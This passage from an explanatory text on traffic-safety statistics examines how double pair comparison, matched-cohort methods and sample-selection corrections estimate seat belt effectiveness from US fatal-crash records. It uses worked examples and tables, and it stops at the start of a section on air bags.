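Each of these fine divisions removes a possible difference between the controls on the two sides of the comparison, but it also makes the samples smaller. The data contained over 30,000 unbelted deaths but, according to *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, only 711 belted drivers and 716 belted right-front passengers had died. Dividing these belted deaths among 46 comparisons made most of the individual estimates very uncertain, so Evans took a weighted average.

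The standard error that Evans attached to each relative risk shows why belted deaths matter so much:

ΔR = R × √(σ² + 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

Here σ is a constant, 0.05 or 0.1, that Evans added to cover uncertainty that more deaths would not reduce. In Kahane's first driver comparison, 1/288 and 1/589 sum to 0.0052, while 1/16,503 and 1/16,786 sum to 0.0001, so the large counts of unbelted deaths add almost nothing to the uncertainty. With σ = 0.05, the standard error of the effectiveness estimate is about 4 percentage points.

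The weighted averages (± standard error) were 42.1 ± 3.8% for drivers and 39.2 ± 4.3% for right-front passengers. Weighting the two seats by how often people occupy them gave 41.4 ± 3.8%, which the 1986 paper rounds to 41 ± 4%. Evans kept the combined error at 3.8 points, rather than the 2.8 points that independent estimates would have given, because the driver and passenger estimates came from largely the same crashes and people who were subjects in one comparison served as controls in another.

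Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range of about 33% to 49%, which is consistent with NHTSA's 45%. Evans thought the two estimates agreed and combined them to get 43 ± 3%. That result follows if NHTSA's range of 40% to 50% is treated as an estimate of 45% with a standard error of 5 points, although the agency set that range partly by judgement.

Kahane's estimate of 47.8% is higher than Evans's 41%, but the gap is about two standard errors. The samples also differ. Kahane included 1985, when belt laws were just starting. Without that year, the same calculation gives 44.7%.

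Evans's method added support for the agency's figure without requiring a measure of crash severity. It also used data on more than a thousand belted deaths, compared with the 32 in Partyka's weighted data.

### Later uses

Other researchers soon took up the method, and its use extended beyond front-seat belts. *Occupant protection device effectiveness in preventing fatalities* (1987), a summary of studies at General Motors Research Laboratories, reports an effectiveness of 18 ± 9% for lap belts in the rear seats and 27 ± 9% for motorcycle helmets. For helmets, the two occupants are the motorcycle's driver and passenger. The estimate that ejection makes a driver 3.82 times as likely to die came from the same method, with ejection replacing belt use as the subject's characteristic.

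Double pair comparison had become NHTSA's preferred way of estimating belt effectiveness by 2013, according to *Effectiveness of Pretensioners and Load Limiters for Enhancing Fatality Reduction* (Kahane, 2013). A pretensioner pulls in the slack in a seat belt almost as soon as a crash begins. A load limiter lets the belt give a little when the force on it passes a set level, to avoid pressing too hard on the chest. NHTSA encouraged both devices but never required them, and all new cars and light trucks had them in the front seats by model year 2008.

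Kahane compared 16,642 vehicles that had both devices with 27,389 that had neither but did have frontal airbags for both front seats. In cars, minivans and car-based SUVs, a belted person's risk of death was 12.8% lower with the devices, with 95% confidence bounds of 2.6% and 23.0%. A belt that had been 45% effective would become about 52% effective. Kahane found no significant effect in truck-based vehicles. Misreported belt use should bias this estimate less than an estimate of the belt's own effectiveness, because the errors should largely cancel if they affect both groups of vehicles equally. But manufacturers improved belts in other ways at about the same time, and Kahane acknowledges that these improvements may account for some of the benefit.

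Double pair comparison also helped to evaluate belts in the centre rear seat. NHTSA required only a lap belt there until a 2002 law led it to require lap and shoulder belts in all new passenger vehicles by September 2007. *Fatality Reduction by Seat Belts in the Center Rear Seat* (Kahane, 2017) used FARS data for 1990–2014, which included 1,512 people in centre rear seats with lap and shoulder belts.

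| Belt and seat | Cars: effectiveness (95% bounds) | Light trucks: effectiveness (95% bounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Lap and shoulder, centre rear | 58% (41–69%) | 75% (63–84%) |
| Lap only, centre rear | 48% (33–59%) | 73% (66–78%) |
| Lap and shoulder, outboard rear | 54% (51–57%) | 75% (73–77%) |

The bounds for the centre seat are wide because people seldom sit there. In cars, the advantage of the lap and shoulder belt over the lap belt was only borderline statistically significant, and in light trucks the two belts hardly differed in effectiveness. Kahane supplemented the basic ratios with logistic regression, a statistical model that can adjust for age and sex together without dividing the sample into many small groups. Since all the data date from after 1986, the estimates also depend on how well analysts can allow for misreported belt use.

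The obvious controls for a back-seat passenger are the people in the front seats. An earlier NHTSA evaluation used the ratio of back-seat to front-seat deaths to compare belted with unbelted passengers in the outboard rear seats.

Evans also used the method to study how age affects survival. He compared 25-year-old drivers with 20-year-old drivers, using passengers of the same age group and sex as controls for both. Among unbelted men travelling with male passengers aged 16 to 24, 3,365 of the 25-year-old drivers and 2,928 of their passengers died, compared with 9,842 of the 20-year-old drivers and 9,649 of their passengers. The relative risk is (3,365/2,928) / (9,842/9,649) = 1.127, so the 25-year-olds were about 13% more likely to die in similar crashes.

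Evans could not compare 70-year-olds directly with 20-year-olds because the two groups rarely travel with passengers of the same age, so he compared each age with the one five years below it and multiplied the resulting risk ratios together. Errors accumulate across these steps, and for unbelted male drivers the risk at 70 came out at 3.25 ± 0.56 times the risk at 20. Combining many types of occupant gave a steadier estimate, with risk rising by 2.5% for each year of age after 20 in men and 2.2% in women. Matching controls by age therefore matters, because a ten-year age gap between two groups of passengers would make their risks differ by about a quarter.

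The same method can compare women's and men's risk of death, and the comparison is easier because the front seats are usually shared by a man and a woman of similar age. Evans (2004), in *Gender, age, and alcohol effects on survival*, gives an example with unbelted drivers aged about 40 and male passengers aged about 20. With female drivers, 90 drivers and 36 passengers died, a ratio of 2.5. With male drivers, 244 drivers and 133 passengers died, a ratio of 1.835. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.36, the women's risk relative to the men's. With all eight control groups, the risk for 40-year-old women was 20 ± 8% higher than for men of the same age. Across cars, light trucks and motorcycles, women aged 20 to 35 had a risk 28 ± 3% higher than men's.

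Some of the evidence about sex also helps check the method. Evans repeated the analysis with only rural crashes and then with only urban ones. The results agreed well, as they should if severity cancels, even though a typical rural crash is about four times as likely to be fatal. In *Gender and Age Influence on Fatality Risk from the Same Physical Impact*, Evans and Gerrish used crashes between two cars with drivers of different sexes instead of two people in one car. They estimated that women's risk was 22 ± 9% higher. The large error makes this a modest check, but it doesn't rely on a passenger.

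*Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) updated the analysis with FARS data for 1975–2020. It excluded rollovers and compared only pairs of occupants whose airbags had both deployed or both not deployed. For 25-year-olds in cars, women's fatality risk relative to men's was 1.201 (95% interval 1.160 to 1.250) over the whole period and 1.117 (1.040 to 1.207) in 2010–2020.

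Abrams and Bass also changed how the errors are calculated. They argue that the constant σ in Evans's formula makes all the separate estimates look about equally precise, so estimates based on very few deaths receive too much weight in the average. They instead counted separately the cars in which the subject died, the control died, or both did, so that the variance reflects the pairing, and obtained their intervals by resampling the data 5,000 times.

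Small samples are still a problem. In the 2010–2020 data, relative risks for belted 25-year-old drivers in cars whose airbags had deployed ranged from 0.38 to 1.95 across the eight control groups. One group had only one female driver death. The weighted average was 1.047, and its interval included 1 (no difference between the sexes).

*Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) updated a 2013 NHTSA study of the same question. NHTSA announced the results in *Newer Cars Appear to Significantly Reduce Gender Disparities in Crash Outcomes*, which reports that the gap between men and women fell significantly from model year 2000 onwards and links the fall to stronger federal safety standards. Abrams and Bass's lower figure for recent years is consistent with this, although its interval overlaps with the one for the whole period.

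## The assumptions behind comparing two people in one car

Double pair comparison cancels out crash severity by assuming that both occupants experience the same crash, that wearing a belt has one fixed effect, R, and that sitting in the passenger seat has another, k. These assumptions hold only roughly in real crashes. The counts also come only from cars with at least two occupants, while most drivers who die are alone. Critics have questioned each of these points, and in several cases researchers have measured how much a violation would affect the estimate.

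### The same crash from two different seats

Two people in one car share the speed, the road and the object they hit, but they sit in different seats. Cummings, McKnight and Weiss (2003), in *Matched-pair cohort methods in traffic crash research*, point out that matching people within a car therefore does not necessarily remove all confounding. For example, when a truck runs into the driver's door, the crash is much more severe for the driver than for the person on the other side.

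*An Overview of United States Traffic Fatalities* (Science Serving Society, 1991), the online text of another chapter of Evans's book, shows how much the relative risk of the two front seats depends on the direction of impact. Evans and a colleague used FARS records for 1975–85, keeping only cars in which the driver and passenger were both unbelted, of the same sex and within three years of each other in age. In all crashes combined, 15,793 drivers and 15,880 right-front passengers died, a ratio of 1.006 ± 0.011, so the two seats were equally dangerous overall. But the passenger was 2.74 times as likely to die as the driver in impacts from the right, and only 0.38 times as likely in impacts from the left.

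So k is not a constant, but this does not bias the estimate as long as the average of k is the same in the cars of belted and unbelted drivers. In the invented figures below, a frontal crash kills 20% of unbelted people in either seat. A side impact kills 40% of unbelted people on the near side and 15% of those on the far side. The belt halves the driver's risk of death in every crash, and no passenger wears one.

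| | Unbelted drivers | Belted drivers, sides balanced | Belted drivers, more impacts from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal crashes | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Impacts from the left | 100 | 200 | 280 |
| Impacts from the right | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| Drivers killed | 215 | 115 | 125 |
| Passengers killed | 215 | 230 | 210 |
| Estimated effectiveness | | 50% | 40% |

In the balanced column, the belted drivers have twice as many side impacts as the unbelted ones, but the estimate is still right because left and right impacts offset each other. The estimate is wrong only in the last column, where the belted drivers' side impacts come mostly from their own side, so passenger deaths are too low a measure of the danger to those drivers.

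An imbalance that large between wearers and non-wearers seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible if, say, wearers drive more in towns and more often turn across oncoming traffic. Cummings and colleagues advise adjusting for any crash characteristic that changes the relative danger of the seats and is also associated with belt use. An analyst can adjust for direction of impact by making a separate comparison for each direction, so that k only has to be constant within each one.

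### When one occupant hits the other

Double pair comparison uses deaths among control occupants to indicate how violent the crashes were, so it assumes that the subject's belt use does not affect the control occupant's risk of death. This assumption may fail when the driver is the subject, because an unbelted driver may be thrown against the passenger and kill them.

If an unbelted driver can hit the passenger and so multiplies the passenger's risk by h, the count D, passengers of unbelted drivers, grows by a factor of h. The other three counts stay the same, so the quotient (A/B) / (C/D) becomes hR instead of R. If the true relative risk is 0.55 and h is 1.2, the quotient is 0.66, and a belt that is 45% effective appears to be 34% effective. An unbelted passenger can also hit the driver, but that error largely cancels because the passengers being compared have the same belt use in both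 sets of cars.

Cummings and Rivara (2004), in *Car occupant death according to the restraint use of other occupants*, used FARS records for 1988–2000 to measure how one occupant's belt use affects another's risk of death. They compared two people in the same car, at least one of whom died, whose neighbours differed in belt use, such as a driver with an unbelted person behind and a front passenger with a belted person behind. In 61,834 front-seat pairs, belted people were 1.20 times as likely to die (95% interval 1.10 to 1.31) if the person behind them was unbelted. An unbelted person in front raised the risk for people in the back seat by about 22%, according to the University of Washington's *Unbelted drivers and passengers can cause fatal injuries to others* (2004).

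If the link is causal, belting the people in back would prevent 1 − 1/1.20, or one in six, of the deaths among belted people with an unbelted person behind them. Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, reports this estimate and the researchers' caution that confounding might explain the finding.

Crash direction helps test whether an unbelted passenger's body injures the driver or cars with unbelted passengers simply have worse crashes. *Influence of the unbelted rear-seat passenger on driver mortality* found that a belted driver's odds of dying in a head-on crash were 2.28 times as high with an unbelted passenger in the back seat as with a belted one. In impacts on the driver's side, the odds did not increase (odds ratio 0.8, interval 0.6 to 1.06). This pattern would be expected if the passenger's body did the damage, because a head-on crash throws the passenger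 forwards and a side impact throws them sideways. If worse crashes were the explanation, the odds should have risen in both.

The odds ratio of 2.28 is probably too high. A car has only one driver, so the study had to compare drivers of different cars, which doesn't remove differences in crash severity the way matching people in the same car does. Odds ratios also exaggerate differences in risk when deaths are common, as they are in fatal-crash records. Evans cites a much lower estimate from a 1987 study by Park, in which an unbelted person in the back raised the risk of people in front by 4 ± 2%.

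All these figures are for people sitting one behind the other. A driver and a front passenger sit side by side, so an unbelted driver is most likely to hit the passenger when the impact comes from the right or the car rolls over. In Kahane's count for 1977–99, impacts from the right account for 12,758 of the 49,588 deaths of unbelted right-front passengers, about a quarter. If an unbelted driver raised the passenger's risk by 20% in all of these crashes and had no effect in any others, h would be about 1.045 overall, and a belt that is 45% effective would appear to be 42.5% effective. Evans thought the real error was smaller, below one percentage point. This error makes the belt look less effective than it is, whereas selective recruitment and false reports of belt use make it look more effective.

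### Differences in age, sex and health

Matching the controls deals with differences between the passengers, but belted and unbelted drivers also differ. In Partyka's towaway data, people wearing lap and shoulder belts were about two and a half years older than the unbelted. Since the risk of death in the same impact rises by about 2.5% a year for men, the age gap raises the belted group's risk by about 6%. A true relative risk of 0.55 would appear as 0.585, and the estimated effectiveness would be about 41% instead of 45%.

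Double pair comparison partly corrects for this without any adjustment, because people tend to travel with others of about their own age. If the belted drivers' passengers are also two and a half years older, A and B both rise by about 6%, so A/B stays the same. Matching the passengers by age but not the drivers would remove this cancellation. Evans reduced the problem by dividing subjects and controls into three age groups, although some age differences must have remained within each group.

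The two groups of drivers also differ in sex, which has a smaller effect. Women wear belts more often than men and are more likely to die in the same impact. Suppose women make up 55% of belted drivers and 40% of unbelted ones, and have a 20% higher risk than men. The belted group's average risk is then about 3% higher (1.11/1.08), which would lower the estimated effectiveness by about 1.5 points.

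Analysts can't match people on characteristics that nobody recorded. Drinking is the most worrying of these, since drinkers are probably more likely to die in the same crash. Evans argues that two people in the same car have probably drunk about the same amount, so the effect cancels out. This seems right for two friends driving home from a bar, but not for a sober, belted driver taking a drunk friend home. The friend's extra risk would add to B and make the belt look more effective than it is.

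Kahane's data for 1977–85 allow a rough test of whether differences in age or sex distort the results. If they do, the estimates should change when an analyst holds age or sex fixed.

| Driver and passenger | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Both aged 30 or under | 55% |
| Driver 30 or under, passenger 31 or over | 39% |
| Driver 31 or over, passenger 30 or under | 35% |
| Both aged 31 or over | 40% |
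| Both men | 56% |
| Male driver, female passenger | 36% |
| Female driver, male passenger | 56% |
| Both women | 51% |

Chance alone can produce a range this wide. When Kahane split the same records randomly into tenths, the estimates ran from 24% to 66%. These groups are larger than a tenth on average, so their estimates should vary less, but a spread of 20 points is still not much evidence of a real difference between them. The early records include so few belted deaths that the test could detect only a very large distortion.

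Some of the variation is real, because frail people also gain less from a belt. Kahane estimated effectiveness in cars by age from the more plentiful records for 1986–99, corrected for misreported belt use. Effectiveness was 50% for people aged 15 to 29, 43% for those aged 55 to 69 and 27% for those 80 or over. An overall figure therefore depends on the ages of the people in the sample as well as the mix of crashes.

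### A belt that works better in milder crashes

The derivation also requires R to be the same at every severity, but real belts become less effective as crashes get worse. We can see how this affects the estimate by changing only the belt in the earlier example of 2,000 crashes. The belt now cuts the driver's risk by 80% in mild crashes, from 2% to 0.4%, and by 40% in severe ones, from 40% to 24%, instead of halving it in both. The passengers are still unbelted.

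| | Unbelted drivers | Belted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild crashes | 500 | 900 |
| Severe crashes | 500 | 100 |
| Drivers killed | 500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.40 = 210 | 900 × 0.004 + 100 × 0.24 = 27.6 |
| Passengers killed | 210 | 900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.40 = 58 |

The estimate is 1 − 27.6/58 = 52%. This is correct for the belted drivers' crashes, in which 58 drivers would have died without belts and 27.6 died with them. But if the unbelted drivers had worn belts, 500 × 0.004 + 500 × 0.24 = 122 of them would have died instead of 210, a reduction of 42%. Across all 2,000 crashes, the reduction is 44%.

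A government considering a belt law wants to know the benefit to people who don't yet wear belts, and in this example the method overstates that benefit by ten points. Partyka's estimates for wearers' and non-wearers' crashes showed a similar gap, which she could detect because she had a measure of damage. Without such a measure, an analyst can't convert an estimate from one mix of crashes to another.

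Belt effectiveness also depends on the type of crash. Kahane's corrected estimates for cars are 10% in impacts on the occupant's own side, 39% in impacts on the far side, 50% in frontal crashes and 74% in rollovers. Non-wearers have more of the crashes in which belts work best. In the 1977–85 records, Kahane found an effectiveness of 54% for drivers who had been drinking or had shown other antisocial behaviour, such as racing or fleeing the police, and 43% for the rest. Kahane attributes the difference to the antisocial drivers having more rollovers and more frontal crashes into fixed objects. But non-wearers' crashes are also more violent, which reduces the benefit of a belt, and it is not clear which effect is larger.

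Evans and a colleague looked for the effect of severity in FARS records from before belt laws. Effectiveness seemed to decline as the recorded damage to the car increased, but this was very uncertain because so few cars were rated below "severe". Effectiveness did not vary systematically with the speed limit, the type of road or whether the crash was rural or urban. This suggests that effectiveness varies less steeply with severity among crashes in FARS than in the invented example.

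The control occupant can cause a related error if k changes with severity. Return to a belt that halves the driver's risk in every crash, and put a frail passenger in every car, with an 8% chance of dying in a mild crash and a 60% chance in a severe one. The passenger is four times as vulnerable as an unbelted driver in a mild crash but only 1.5 times as vulnerable in a severe one. Beside the unbelted drivers, 500 × 0.08 + 500 × 0.60 = 340 passengers die, and beside the belted drivers, 900 × 0.08 + 100 × 0.60 = 132. The estimate is

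1 − (29/132) / (210/340) = 64%

although the true effectiveness is 50%.

Choosing controls who resemble the subjects solves the problem of differing vulnerability, because two people of similar age are about equally vulnerable at any crash severity. Matching the controls across the two sets of cars doesn't help, since both sets already have the same kind of passenger. *Matched cohort analysis in traffic injury epidemiology* cautions that the assumption of a common crash severity may be questionable when children are paired with adults.

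### Drivers travelling alone

One reason belts might not work equally well for drivers with and without a passenger is that, in an impact from the right, an unbelted driver is thrown across the car and a passenger's body cushions the impact. An unbelted driver who is alone hits the far side of the car instead, so belts help lone drivers more than the estimate suggests. Evans calculated that this lowers the overall estimate by less than one percentage point.

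Lone drivers also have a different mix of crashes from drivers with passengers. According to Evans, they have more frontal crashes and fewer rollovers, but Kahane describes them as slightly overinvolved in rollovers. When Evans combined belt effectiveness in each direction of impact with each group's mix of crashes, overall effectiveness differed by only 0.1 points between the groups.

Kahane made a fuller adjustment with the 1986–99 records. He divided crashes into eight types, made a separate double pair comparison for each type and seat, and weighted the 16 results by the number of unbelted people who died in each type of crash, including drivers travelling alone. All the effectiveness figures below are too high because of misreported belt use. Kahane corrected for this only at the end.

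| Type of crash | Driver: effectiveness before correction | Driver: unbelted deaths, 1977–99 | Passenger: effectiveness before correction | Passenger: unbelted deaths, 1977–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, one vehicle | 72% | 42,082 | 66% | 10,581 |
| Frontal, several vehicles | 59% | 50,222 | 55% | 14,095 |
| Left side, one vehicle | 40% | 9,126 | 59% | 1,430 |
| Left side, several vehicles | 36% | 17,767 | 46% | 2,549 |
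| Right side, one vehicle | 61% | 7,342 | 48% | 3,880 |
| Right side, several vehicles | 54% | 11,089 | 20% | 8,878 |
| Rollover | 82% | 21,970 | 80% | 6,103 |
| Rear and other | 69% | 5,374 | 65% | 2,072 |

Of the 50,222 unbelted drivers who died in frontal crashes with other vehicles, for example, about 20,800 would still have died with a belt on. Across all 16 groups, belts would have reduced the 214,560 deaths to 86,133. Multiplying by 1.369, Kahane's correction for misreporting, raises that to about 118,000, so the effectiveness is 1 − 118,000/214,560 = 45.0%. The simple comparison gave 47.8% with the same correction.

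The adjustment therefore lowers the estimate by less than three points. Sampling error matters more, since Kahane puts it at ±6.5 points or more. The adjustment also deals with most of the problem of impacts from different sides, because it compares people only within each type of crash. But it doesn't account for other differences between crashes. It treats a lone driver who falls asleep and hits a tree at 3 a.m. the same as a couple who hit a tree on a Sunday afternoon, even if the lone driver's crash is more violent.

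### Matched pairs and regression

Epidemiologists have their own methods for comparing people in the same car, called matched-pair cohort methods. A cohort study starts with people who differ in some exposure, such as wearing a belt, and compares how often each group has the outcome. In a matched-pair cohort study, each exposed person is paired with an unexposed person who shares the conditions that might confound the result.

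Cummings and McKnight (2004), in *Analysis of matched cohort data*, illustrate the calculation with 311 pairs of Australian twins. In each pair, one twin had used cannabis before the age of 17 and the other had not. Both twins later used cocaine in 61 pairs, only the early cannabis user did in 88, only the other twin did in 21, and neither did in 141. The risk of cocaine use was (61 + 88)/311 for the early users and (61 + 21)/311 for their twins. The 311 cancels in the risk ratio, which is 149/82, or about 1.8. The 141 pairs with no cocaine use don't affect the ratio, and neither would cars in which both people survived, so matched cohort methods, like double pair comparison, can use records of fatal crashes alone.

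Kahane's counts for 1977–85 include 1,301 cars in which exactly one of the two people in front wore a belt.

| Who died | Only the driver belted | Only the passenger belted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belted person only | 186 | 152 | 338 |
| Unbelted person only | 487 | 300 | 787 |
| Both | 102 | 74 | 176 |

Altogether 338 + 176 = 514 belted people and 787 + 176 = 963 unbelted people died, so the relative risk is

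514 / 963 = 0.53

which is an effectiveness of 47%, close to the 47.8% from double pair comparison. The formula that Cummings and McKnight's software uses gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 51%.

This is the *Mantel–Haenszel* estimate, named after the two statisticians who published this way of combining many small tables in 1959. Here each car is a table. Cars in which both people or neither wore a belt don't count, because they have no belted person to compare with an unbelted one. Using only the cars in which one person died would give 338/787 = 0.43. This is an odds ratio, and because deaths are common in these cars, it would overstate the effectiveness as 57%. In the twin data, the odds ratio was 4.2 and the risk ratio was 1.8.

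The Mantel–Haenszel estimate ignores seat position, and Cummings and colleagues warn that it can be biased if one seat is more dangerous than the other. Suppose the passenger seat is 20% more dangerous and a belt halves the risk of death. In one group of crashes, only the driver wears a belt, and 300 drivers would have died without one, so 150 belted drivers and 360 unbelted passengers die. In a second group, only the passenger wears a belt, and 60 belted passengers and 100 unbelted drivers die. The estimated risk ratio is 210/460 = 0.46 instead of 0.5, because most of the unbelted people were in the more dangerous seat. Double pair comparison corrects for this with its second ratio. In the 1977–85 data the two seats were about equally dangerous, so the correction makes little difference.

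*Conditional Poisson regression* does the same job with a statistical model. It gives each car its own unknown level of danger, c, to represent everything the occupants share. An unbelted driver's risk is c, a belt multiplies the wearer's risk by R, and the passenger seat multiplies it by k. In a car where only the driver is belted, the driver's risk is cR and the passenger's is ck, so the probability that any given death was the driver's is

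cR / (cR + ck) = R / (R + k)

and c disappears. The analyst then finds the values of R and k that best fit the recorded deaths.

If k is set to 1, each death in a car with one belted person has probability R/(1 + R) of being the belted person's. In the data, 514 of the 1,477 deaths in these cars were of belted people, and solving R/(1 + R) = 514/1,477 gives R = 514/963, exactly the Mantel–Haenszel estimate. Estimating k as well, from all 30,665 cars, gives R = 0.54 and k = 1.03, for an effectiveness of 46%. Cox regression, a model designed for survival times, gives the same results as the Poisson model when everyone in a pair is followed for the same length of time.

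For a model this simple, regression adds almost nothing to the hand calculation, but it lets the analyst add more terms. Terms for age and sex can replace the many separate comparisons that Evans had to make and average. An interaction term, which lets one factor's effect depend on another, can allow the relative danger of the seats to vary with the direction of impact, as Cummings and colleagues recommend. Another can allow the belt's effect to vary with age. The model can also include cars with three or more occupants.

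*Inclusion of adult vehicle occupants in matched-cohort studies of child restraint effectiveness* (2010) tested the matched-cohort method on 10,000 simulated crashed vehicles carrying adults and children. Crash severity influenced who wore a belt and changed how well belts worked, yet conditional Poisson regression estimated a relative risk of 0.54 for children's seat belts when the true value was 0.53, and 0.42 for child safety seats when the true value was 0.40. The researchers concluded that severity caused no bias. This suggests that moderate variation in k causes little error, but a steeper change, like the one with the frail passengers, could still cause a larger one.

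Cummings and McKnight report that conditional Poisson regression gives confidence intervals that are too wide, although the difference rarely matters in large samples. For the 1977–85 pairs, the interval widens only from 41–51% to 41–52%. Regression also can't adjust for anything the police didn't record, or correct for belt use they recorded wrongly.

With all of these methods, the information about belts still comes mainly from cars in which one person was belted and the other was not, as Evans notes for double pair comparison. These were 4% of the cars in the 1977–85 data, and the rest mostly show how the two seats compare. If the belt's effect varies with crash severity, the estimate applies to the crashes of that 4%, which may have been milder than those of cars where nobody wore a belt. Kahane's estimates with unbelted and belted controls agree closely, but this doesn't rule out that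 possibility, because the two kinds of car behind them may have had similar crashes. The estimate with unbelted controls comes mainly from cars in which only the driver was belted, and the one with belted controls from cars in which only the passenger was.

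## Records that exist only because somebody died

Because FARS contains only fatal crashes, a belt that works can keep a crash out of the file. If a belted driver travelling alone hits a tree, the crash enters FARS only if the driver dies. This bias, called *sample selection*, arises because the outcome under study determines which cases are recorded. It usually works in the opposite direction to confounding, since the careful driving of belt wearers makes belts look more effective than they are, while the missing survivors make them look less effective.

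The invented figures below describe 2,000 two-car crashes, all equally violent, in which each car carries only its driver. In each crash, the first driver has a 20% chance of dying without a belt and a 10% chance with one, so the belt is 50% effective. The other driver always has a 10% chance of dying.

| | First driver unbelted | First driver belted |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First drivers who died | 200 | 100 |
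| Other drivers who died | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes in which both died | 20 | 10 |
| Crashes in FARS | 280 | 190 |
| First drivers' death rate in all crashes | 20% | 10% |
| First drivers' death rate in FARS | 71% | 53% |

Comparing death rates within FARS would give an effectiveness of 1 − 52.6/71.4 = 26%, about half the true figure. The belt prevented 100 deaths, but 90 of the crashes in which it did so are missing from FARS because the other driver survived too.

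Real crashes vary in severity, which makes the error worse. It takes a harder crash to kill a belted person than an unbelted one, so the belted people in FARS tend to have been in harder crashes than those in a complete file.

Double pair comparison avoids the problem because it counts only deaths, and FARS has all of them. If the other driver serves as the control in the example, the ratio of deaths is 100/100 = 1 when the first driver is belted and 200/100 = 2 when unbelted. This gives a relative risk of 0.5 and the correct effectiveness of 50%. The 1,530 unrecorded crashes would add no deaths to either count.

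### Keeping crashes in which someone in the other vehicle died

Levitt and Porter, in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness* (1999, published in a journal in 2001), proposed a way to use the survivors as well. To show how badly selection distorts death rates, they first grouped the people in fatal crashes from 1994–97 by the total number of occupants in each crash.

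| Occupants in all vehicles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate, all fatal crashes | 100% | 53.8% | 39.3% | 31.8% | 26.9% |
| Death rate, if someone in a different vehicle died | – | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Extra people in a crash raise the chance that somebody else's death will bring it into the file, so FARS includes more of the survivors even though the crash is no safer. The pattern disappears in the bottom row, where the death rate stays near 7%.

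Levitt and Porter therefore kept only two-vehicle crashes in which someone in the other vehicle had died. FARS records such a crash whether or not the person under study dies, so that person's belt use cannot affect whether the record exists. In the example, this leaves 100 crashes with an unbelted first driver, 20 of whom died, and 100 with a belted first driver, 10 of whom died. The estimate is again 50%. Unlike double pair comparison within a car, this method can include drivers travelling alone in two-vehicle crashes.

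In their model, a person's chance of dying depends on the belt, on recorded facts such as age and vehicle weight, on the unrecorded severity of the crash, and on personal factors such as a weak heart. Severity includes the exact speed and angle of impact and the distance to a hospital, and it may differ between the two vehicles. The model needs some assumptions:

- If two crashes are alike in severity and in everything recorded, the death of someone in the other vehicle says nothing more about a person's own chances. Drunk drivers may still hit sober ones more often than chance would predict.
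- Among the crashes kept, severity is unrelated to belt use once the recorded facts are held fixed.
- Belt use is also unrelated to the personal factors, which is necessary if the result is to count as the effect of the belt.

The data covered front-seat occupants of cars and light trucks from about model year 1990 on. The restriction cut the sample from about 40,000 people to about 20,000 and the death rate from 38.6% to 9.0%. Levitt and Porter then used regression to control for age, sex, seat, the weights of both vehicles, both drivers' records, the speed limit, the time of day and several other factors. Standard errors, in brackets, are in percentage points.

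| Main impact | Cars: all fatal crashes | Cars: corrected | Light trucks: all fatal crashes | Light trucks: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly frontal | 33% (1) | 50% (3) | 51% (2) | 64% (3) |
| Partly frontal | 28% (2) | 59% (6) | 52% (2) | 71% (5) |
| Not frontal | 21% (1) | 70% (7) | 48% (2) | 76% (10) |

For cars, the uncorrected estimates are well below the official estimate of 45%, and the corrected ones are above it. Levitt and Porter summarised the corrected results as about 60% effectiveness.

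### Whether the correction goes too far

The assumption about severity is the weakest. In the earlier example of 2,000 crashes, belted drivers had 100 severe crashes and unbelted drivers had 500. The belt halved every risk, a plain comparison of drivers gave 86%, and double pair comparison gave the correct 50%. We can replace the unbelted passenger with an unbelted driver in another car who faces the same risks, and keep only the crashes in which that other driver died.

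- Unbelted first drivers: 10 mild and 200 severe crashes remain, and 10 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.40 = 80.2 of the 210 drivers die, or 38%.
- Belted first drivers: 18 mild and 40 severe crashes remain, and 18 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.20 = 8.2 of the 58 drivers die, or 14%.

The estimate is 1 − 14.1/38.2 = 63%. Requiring a death in the other car removes much of the confounding because it discards most of the mild crashes. Some confounding remains, since 31% of the belted drivers' remaining crashes are mild, compared with 5% of the unbelted drivers', and removing it requires using the recorded facts.

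Levitt and Porter's long list of controls hardly changed the results. For direct frontal impacts in cars, the estimated effectiveness was 49% without any controls and 50% with all of them. That could mean little confounding was left to remove, or that the controls were poor substitutes for crash severity. The controls did not include vehicle speed or whether the driver had been drinking.

One of the paper's checks suggests that some confounding remained. Levitt and Porter repeated the regressions using only differences between people in the same vehicle, which removes the effect of everything those people share. The estimates for cars fell from 50% to 38% in direct frontal impacts and from 59% to 35% in partly frontal ones. For light trucks they fell from 64% to 53% and from 71% to 57%. More than 70% of the vehicles had only one person in them and could not be used in this comparison, so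 the standard errors are between 10 and 18 points and no single drop is strong evidence. But all four estimates fell, as they would if belted people had still been in milder crashes.

The crashes that remain are also unusual. If someone in the other vehicle died, the vehicle under study was more likely to be the heavier one and to have hit the other with its front. Direct frontal impacts made up 73% of the restricted sample and 54% of the full one. Belts tend to work better in less violent crashes, so the estimate for these people may be higher than for all occupants. When Levitt and Porter kept only vehicles of similar weight, the light truck estimates dropped to 51% for direct frontal impacts and 57% for partly frontal ones, though the car estimates barely changed. They warn that their results may not apply outside the sample, which has no single-vehicle crashes. In Kahane's counts for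 1977–99, frontal and side single-vehicle crashes caused more than a third of unbelted drivers' deaths.

The belt records are a further difficulty because many of them rest on self-reports, since about 91% of the people in the restricted sample survived. Levitt and Porter tried counting the 8% of people with missing belt use first as all belted and then as all unbelted, and the estimates fell only slightly. This test doesn't address false reports. Kahane's double pair estimates for 1986–99 also come to 60% before the correction for misreporting. Most of the apparent conflict between 60% and 45% may therefore come from the belt records, which both methods use, rather than from sample selection.

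### The air bag version

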